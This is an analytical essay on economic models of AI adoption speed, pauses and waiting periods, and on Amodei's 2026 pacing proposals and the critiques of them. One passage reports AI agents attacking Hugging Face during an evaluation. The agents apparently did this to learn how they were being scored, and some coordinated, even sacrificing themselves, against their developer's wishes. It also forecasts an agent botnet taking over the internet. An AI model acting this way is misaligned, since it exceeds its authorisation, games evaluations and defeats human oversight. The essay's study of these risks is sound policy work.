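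Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly when the damage it could cause would exceed what it produces. They assume that a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong, so the damage in sectors that can't switch back grows as quickly as the technology does. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay gives up a smaller share of them. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent.

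The size of that effect depends heavily on the 4 percent discount rate. The present value of a permanent loss is about 71 times its first-year amount if the loss grows at 2.6 percent a year, and 500 times if it grows at 3.8 percent. At growth of 4 percent or more the total would be infinite, so the model can't be applied to the 10 percent growth that Jones considers. The result also reverses when the damage is small enough that a sector would still produce more than it harms after a disaster. In that case, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

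Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of harm arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and compares it with a case where harm shows up only in real use. In that case, more use makes people more likely to discover the harm early, while they can still act on it.

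Suppose a technology brings benefits of $100 billion in each of two periods but, if it is harmful, also does $400 billion of damage in each. If society has no chance to learn whether the technology is harmful, it should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. The table applies Gans's equations to this example, ignoring discounting and assuming that the laboratory catches half of harmful technologies before the second period. It shows how much of the technology society should adopt in the first period.

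| Chance of harm | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | About two-thirds | All | None |
| 27% | All | About 45% | None | None |

At a 27 percent chance of harm, full adoption loses $8 billion on average in the first period. But if adoption is reversible and people learn from use, they will know by the second period whether to continue, with a 73 percent chance of gaining another $100 billion. Someone this pessimistic should therefore adopt the technology to find out whether it is harmful. If a laboratory can supply the same kind of evidence, they have no reason to accept the early loss. If adoption can't be reversed, a partial rollout is best when people can learn only from use, and they should wait if they can learn in a laboratory.

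Gans expects laboratory tests to work well for products such as drugs, and less well where the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test that misses the effects of everyone using it. He is mostly concerned with harms like job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his argument for early use doesn't apply to extinction.

The evidence from AI so far is mixed. Anthropic found Mythos Preview's hacking skills before any public release, while Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users after its launch. Gans also assumes that the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to use. If releasing a system to a small share of users would reveal most problems, a staged release gives up less safety than his equations imply, and full adoption would reveal little more.

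### Risk per year and risk per step

Whether waiting makes people safer depends on how the danger accumulates. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) separate state risk, which people face for as long as they live with a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing something new. For example, the first nuclear test carried a transition risk, and the arsenals that followed have carried a state risk every year since.

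Suppose humanity must pass through a stage of technology that carries a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe each year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 9.5 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk falls to 4.9 percent. If progress stops at this stage, catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Faster progress can therefore make people safer even when the next few years look more dangerous, as long as a safer stage follows.

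Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that as people get richer, they should be willing to give up more consumption for safety, as they are in Jones's model. Risk could then rise and later fall, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. The argument assumes that governments act on that willingness and that technology speeds up in all areas. If dangerous technologies speed up but protective ones don't, the total risk can rise, and in one of their examples the chance of survival falls to zero.

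With transition risk, speed may not matter. If there are ten steps ahead and each has a 1 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the total risk is 9.6 percent whether people take the steps in ten years or in fifty. Stopping for good before the last step would lower the total. Slowing down would help only if the extra time made each step safer, or if taking many steps at once made each one more dangerous. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, that faster growth raises transition risk if simultaneous steps make each other more dangerous. They still conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

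*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the same distinction to argue for delay. In its main comparison, postponing superintelligence by a year lowers the risk from AI by about 1 percent and adds only 0.0001 percent of natural risk. The risk of nuclear war, about 1 in 1,000 per century, adds little more. Delay is clearly safer on these numbers, but they depend on the assumption that a year of waiting makes AI safer.

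Bostrom's waiting times depended on the same effect, which nobody has measured. Li Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that slowing development makes each new step safer only if safety research succeeds, and that it exposes people to existing models for longer. A pause prevents new steps while it lasts, but existing models remain dangerous. The case for delay is therefore strongest if most of the danger comes from future models and safety research is productive, and weakest if most of the danger comes from models that people can already download.

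### What the models can support

None of these economists measured the chance of an AI catastrophe. Jones calls his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up", and Acemoglu and Lensman chose their 20 percent by doubling the median answer in a survey. Citing any of these papers as evidence that AI is dangerous or safe enough would be circular.

The models are more useful for deciding what evidence to ask for. In Jones's model, the prospect that AI will make everyone rich is a weak argument against a restriction if γ is 2 or more, however high the growth forecast. The prospect that AI will cure diseases is a much stronger argument, but people who make it should have to show how many years sooner the cures would arrive and how many people would get them. People who want a delay should have to say what researchers would do with the time and how anyone would know whether the delay had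 worked. Records of past incidents could help settle Gans's dispute with Acemoglu and Lensman by showing how often developers found a harm in testing and how often it appeared only in use.

Most of these calculations also assume a single decision-maker who can choose when to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms, each of which would prefer to stop if the other did. If each firm can see immediately that its rival has stopped, they continue only up to a definite limit, though this can be further than a monopolist would go. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster is certain.

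## Proposals in 2026 to slow frontier development

In September 2026, Amodei, the head of one of the competing developers, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that all of them pace development. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require pacing. Both essays weigh benefits against risks, but neither quantifies what would be lost by slowing down.

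### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and make economies grow much faster. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he is well aware that people can die because of delays.

Amodei thought the pause that others called for in 2023 made little sense because researchers could have done little with the time. The models of that period couldn't deceive well or act as agents, and he compares doing safety research on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal about what goes wrong by studying today's models. He believes safety research could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability.

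There is a little evidence that AI safety research has become more productive. Noahpinion, an economics blog, describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 percent. This is only one project, run by a company with an interest in the result, and these figures don't measure how much the work reduced the risk to people.

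The attack on Hugging Face in July was one of two developments that convinced Amodei pacing had become necessary. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a cybersecurity evaluation. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May but didn't start hacking other companies until July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and found that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and Amodei notes that some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed.

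The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar motives might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack is good evidence that agents can work together against their developer's wishes. His forecast also depends on developers failing to correct this behaviour as their models improve, and the timing is his own judgement. He points to milder incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, as evidence that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI.

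AI had also begun to speed up AI research. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with the research.

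Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers speed up too. That reason is plausible, and METR's estimate is more trustworthy than a company's own announcement because METR's researchers saw the evidence. But other researchers can't check most of that evidence. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and much research consists of deciding which tasks are worth doing.

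### Why Amodei rejects a general pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This leaves the burden of evidence with those who want a pause, and he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

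The third reason is the most disputed. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI companies to pause research on more capable models as soon as possible.

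Others think the evidence that persuaded Amodei to slow down justifies much stronger measures. After METR's report, Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down. Jurkovic argues that avoiding catastrophe on that timetable may require aggressive pacing or a pause within six to twelve months. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*. These critics largely agree with Amodei that research is speeding up, but disagree with him about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe.

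### The waiting period

Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess the risks of new frontier models, have outsiders test the models, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. These duties go well beyond the disclosures that SB 53 requires. The law would also let the government block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

The remaining part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A developer that trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

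During the wait, the developer could test the new model and use it for safety research, while its capability researchers kept using the previous model. As Amodei words it, the rule doesn't stop the developer from selling the new model in the meantime, so a hospital or software company could have it as soon as it passed any legally required tests. The main loss to the public is that every later model would arrive somewhat later.

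*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter law. A developer would file a short digital fingerprint of a model with an auditor, and could then use the model only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The developer could keep training the model during that time, because blocking training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would pile up unused until training resumed. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

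Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. It is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

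### How much time a wait would buy

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waits of 60 and 14 days in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies again to each new AI model. The delay is limited because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

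Lifland used the same group's model to estimate the delay to two earlier milestones:

| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These figures are medians of wide ranges. Lifland also makes what he calls a generous assumption, that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. A law that covered only significantly better models might achieve less, because a developer could improve its models in steps too small for the law to cover. Since both sets of estimates come from one group's model, their agreement doesn't independently confirm either.

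These delays are all much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants. In Gould and Bostock's estimates, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days, down from 2.6 for a 14-day wait. At the 60-day rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days, but it would probably need to be longer because the ratio is already falling.

Anthropic's own measures would achieve even less. Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low, since Anthropic's other research continues. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) makes a rough estimate that the 14-day wait gains Anthropic at most 84 days, assuming that humans lose control after six more generations of Claude and that no progress happens during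 the waits. He considers this hopelessly inadequate. Because the effect is small, the public also gives up very little, so the 14-day wait is easier to defend as practice for a longer one than as protection.

### When extra time makes people safer

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that safe development depends on progress in safety research, the ability to evaluate risk, and restraint on capabilities. Restraint has drawbacks, so the case for it rests largely on the progress it allows in safety research and risk evaluation.

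In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out when a month's pause lowers the risk. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. A month's pause saves roughly

mA − w

where A is the danger still to come, m is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the danger of keeping the current model running for that month. A and w are cumulative hazards, which add up over time. A total hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).

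Gan's numbers come from an AI Futures Project example in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to beating top experts at virtually every mental task, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. At the start, A is 1.386, m is 0.086 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. If m were zero, the pause would only add risk. By month 16, the current model is very dangerous and less danger lies ahead, so another month's pause makes catastrophe more likely.

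A longer pause helps more if the developer moves computing power from capability research into safety research. In this scenario, a 12-month pause at the start with that shift cuts the risk to 15 percent. Pausing later, as in Bostrom's plan for a brief pause near the end, is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier lessons stop applying to them. If research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge no longer applies, the best pause starts after about nine months and leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start.

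Gan shows that governments can't always keep a promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. In the scenario, the monthly chance of catastrophe must not exceed about 5 percent, and no advance may arrive more than a year late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the leader. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them would take about 17 months.

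The deadline allows 30 months, so this looks feasible. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. One plan is to spend a year on safety research alone and then develop AI at the original pace, but this works only if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk, and customers get no service from the developer for two and a half years.

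The weak point is m, which nobody has measured. Nobody has measured the rate of safety progress in Bostrom's calculation either. Gan chose the value of m so that a year's pause with the usual amount of safety work would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, the reduction that the AI Futures Project judged strict risk limits could achieve. The equations therefore can't be used to confirm that pausing works, but they do show that m is the most important thing to measure for a government considering a pause.

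### Who gives up computing power

Developers can also shift computing power from customers to safety research without delaying new models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a developer that uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety. The 18-month scenario and its 75 percent risk stay the same.

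If customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of service, developers can maintain a constant safety share of nearly 15 percent, which cuts the risk from 75 to 58 percent. Concentrating the safety work early cuts it to 51 percent for the same loss to customers, because early knowledge protects people from every later model and customers lose less while models are weaker and computing power is scarcer. If the risk starts at 25 percent, the same approach cuts it to 14 percent.

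Taking computing power from capability research rather than from customers would slow the arrival of new models and give safety research more time. In the baseline, each unit taken from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than a unit taken from customers. Which source is better depends on how much of the computing power freed from capability research customers can use once development is finished. If they can use all of it immediately, they lose a lot by waiting longer for it, and they lose 68 percent more from a unit taken from research than from one taken directly from them. If they can't use any of it, they lose slightly less when the unit comes from research.

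The choice matters more as customers give up more. The table shows the remaining risk for the best plans Gan found, starting from 75 percent:

| Services customers give up | Only customers supply extra computing power | Research can supply it too, and customers can use all the freed power later | Research can supply it too, and customers can use none of it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
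| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

Gan finds that once research takes more than 64 percent of a developer's computing power, the computing power for extra safety work should come from research, however much customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use as well as research, so it suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic should take the computing power from capability research.

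The sacrifice looks small even at much lower levels of risk. If the risk starts at 5 percent, the early safety work in Gan's plan cuts it by 2.4 percentage points, to 2.6 percent. If AI services are worth as much as the entire American economy, about $85,000 a person per year, two months of them are worth about $15,000 a person. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, then at Jones's value of $10 million per life, a reduction in risk of 0.15 percentage points would be enough to justify that cost. The plan could therefore be much less effective than Gan assumes and still be worth its cost.

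It also doesn't delay new models, so it avoids the objection about delayed cures unless medical researchers are among the customers who lose service. A harder problem is that some safety research makes models more capable. Gan tests a fixed division of computing power, chosen by minimax regret, for a regulator who doesn't know how safety research works. Not knowing how productive the research is adds almost nothing to the risk, but not knowing whether it also advances capabilities can leave the risk about six percentage points higher than necessary.

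### The case against slowing down

If superintelligence would bring cures that prevent half of the world's 170,000 daily deaths, a 126-day delay would allow nearly 11 million preventable deaths. Supporters of the delay can't name anyone it would save. They are asking sick people to give up treatment because of forecasts that rest on one model and a few people's judgement. The agency in Amodei's plan could also extend the delay, and its officials would have a strong reason to do so, because they would be blamed for a disaster but not for a late cure.

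The 11 million lives lost to a 60-day wait are about 0.13 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people, so the wait would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.13 percentage points to break even. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1 percent should reject the wait, since even removing that risk completely wouldn't make up for the lives lost. Someone who puts it at 5 percent should accept the wait if it removes at least about a fortieth of the risk.

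The result also depends on how productive safety research is. With a starting risk of 5 percent, Gan's equations imply that a full month's pause at the start lowers the risk by about 0.4 percentage points, while the harm from delaying cures by a month is equivalent to adding about 0.03 points of risk. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, the pause would lower the risk by about 0.03 points, roughly equal to the harm from delayed cures. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous could therefore still oppose a pause if they expect safety researchers to accomplish very little with the extra time.

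A pause might also last much longer than intended. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI has advanced quickly because investors keep spending more, and that they might not return once the momentum is gone. In that case, a pause would bring an "AI winter", and people might permanently lose superintelligence and the cures it could provide. The argument is stronger against a halt to all development than against Amodei's waiting period, during which companies would still have new models to sell.

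The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, so a 126-day delay would use up about four months of the United States' lead over China. If a Chinese developer took the lead, American rules would no longer cover the most dangerous models, and the United States would have given up benefits without making anyone safer. But the same group estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up even if the leader stopped completely, because it would still have to make the advances itself. On that estimate, the United States could wait 60 days without losing its lead, but not the many years that Lifland thinks necessary. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also wants to slow China by other means and supports three bills on export controls and chip security.

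Critics also suspect Amodei's motives. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. The charge is reasonable on its face, since Amodei heads a leading company and has proposed assessments, outside tests and resident evaluators that a large company can afford more easily than a small one. He also wants developers to coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and he concedes that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly usually harm their customers. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors at least didn't expect the plan to hurt the company.

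The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Compulsory testing could well protect established companies if it applied to small ones too. A waiting period mainly restricts whoever has just built the most capable model, which gives weaker competitors time to catch up. Amodei also opposes two measures that a company seeking only protection would probably have asked for: a broad ban on state AI laws, and a shield from lawsuits for companies that comply with the new rules.

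Some critics instead suspect that Anthropic won't slow down at all. When the company earlier suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine. Anthropic has since delayed a training run and adopted the 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that it has lost little of its lead as a result.

### One developer's restraint and joint restraint

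Häggström thinks Anthropic should slow down regardless of what its rivals do. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. Amodei has taken small steps alone, but for the full 60 to 90 days he wants a law that also binds his competitors.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

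In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies may both keep developing AI even when each would stop if the other did. The danger comes from developing the most advanced technology, so if one company stops and its rival moves ahead, the danger continues and the company that stopped loses profits. As long as the risk is low compared with the profits, each company continues whatever the other does.

In one of the paper's examples, a company without a rival would stop at a technology level of about 1.9. Two rivals that see each other's decisions immediately could still continue to about 3.5, where the danger per unit of time is nearly twice as high.

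If each company learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay, each would rather wait for that confirmation before stopping itself. Trust also matters, because a company may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster. When it is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. When it is high, two companies that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can first make things worse by reducing the disadvantage of waiting for the other company to stop.

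In this model a company that stops can never start again, which makes stopping first especially damaging. Irving (2026) proposes a reversible pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. The company would stop its frontier training runs, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if its rivals didn't follow. Customers would keep the existing models and might get better products built on them. The company would risk a few months of its lead to find out whether its rivals were willing to stop.

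Some people think companies could more easily promise a pause if it were conditional on their rivals pausing too. Irving disagrees, because each company would then have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the condition had been met. Amodei wants every frontier developer to have resident evaluators, who could supply better evidence. Anthropic has already begun working with some of these evaluators.

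No such evaluators work in both American and Chinese companies. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if China insisted on racing, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing the race. Amodei would seek cooperation with China while keeping export controls, and welcomes a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

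A waiting period would be especially hard to verify between countries. Inspectors can detect large computing centres and may be able to tell whether chips are training a model or serving customers. But to check a waiting period, they would have to know which model a company's researchers were using on a given day.
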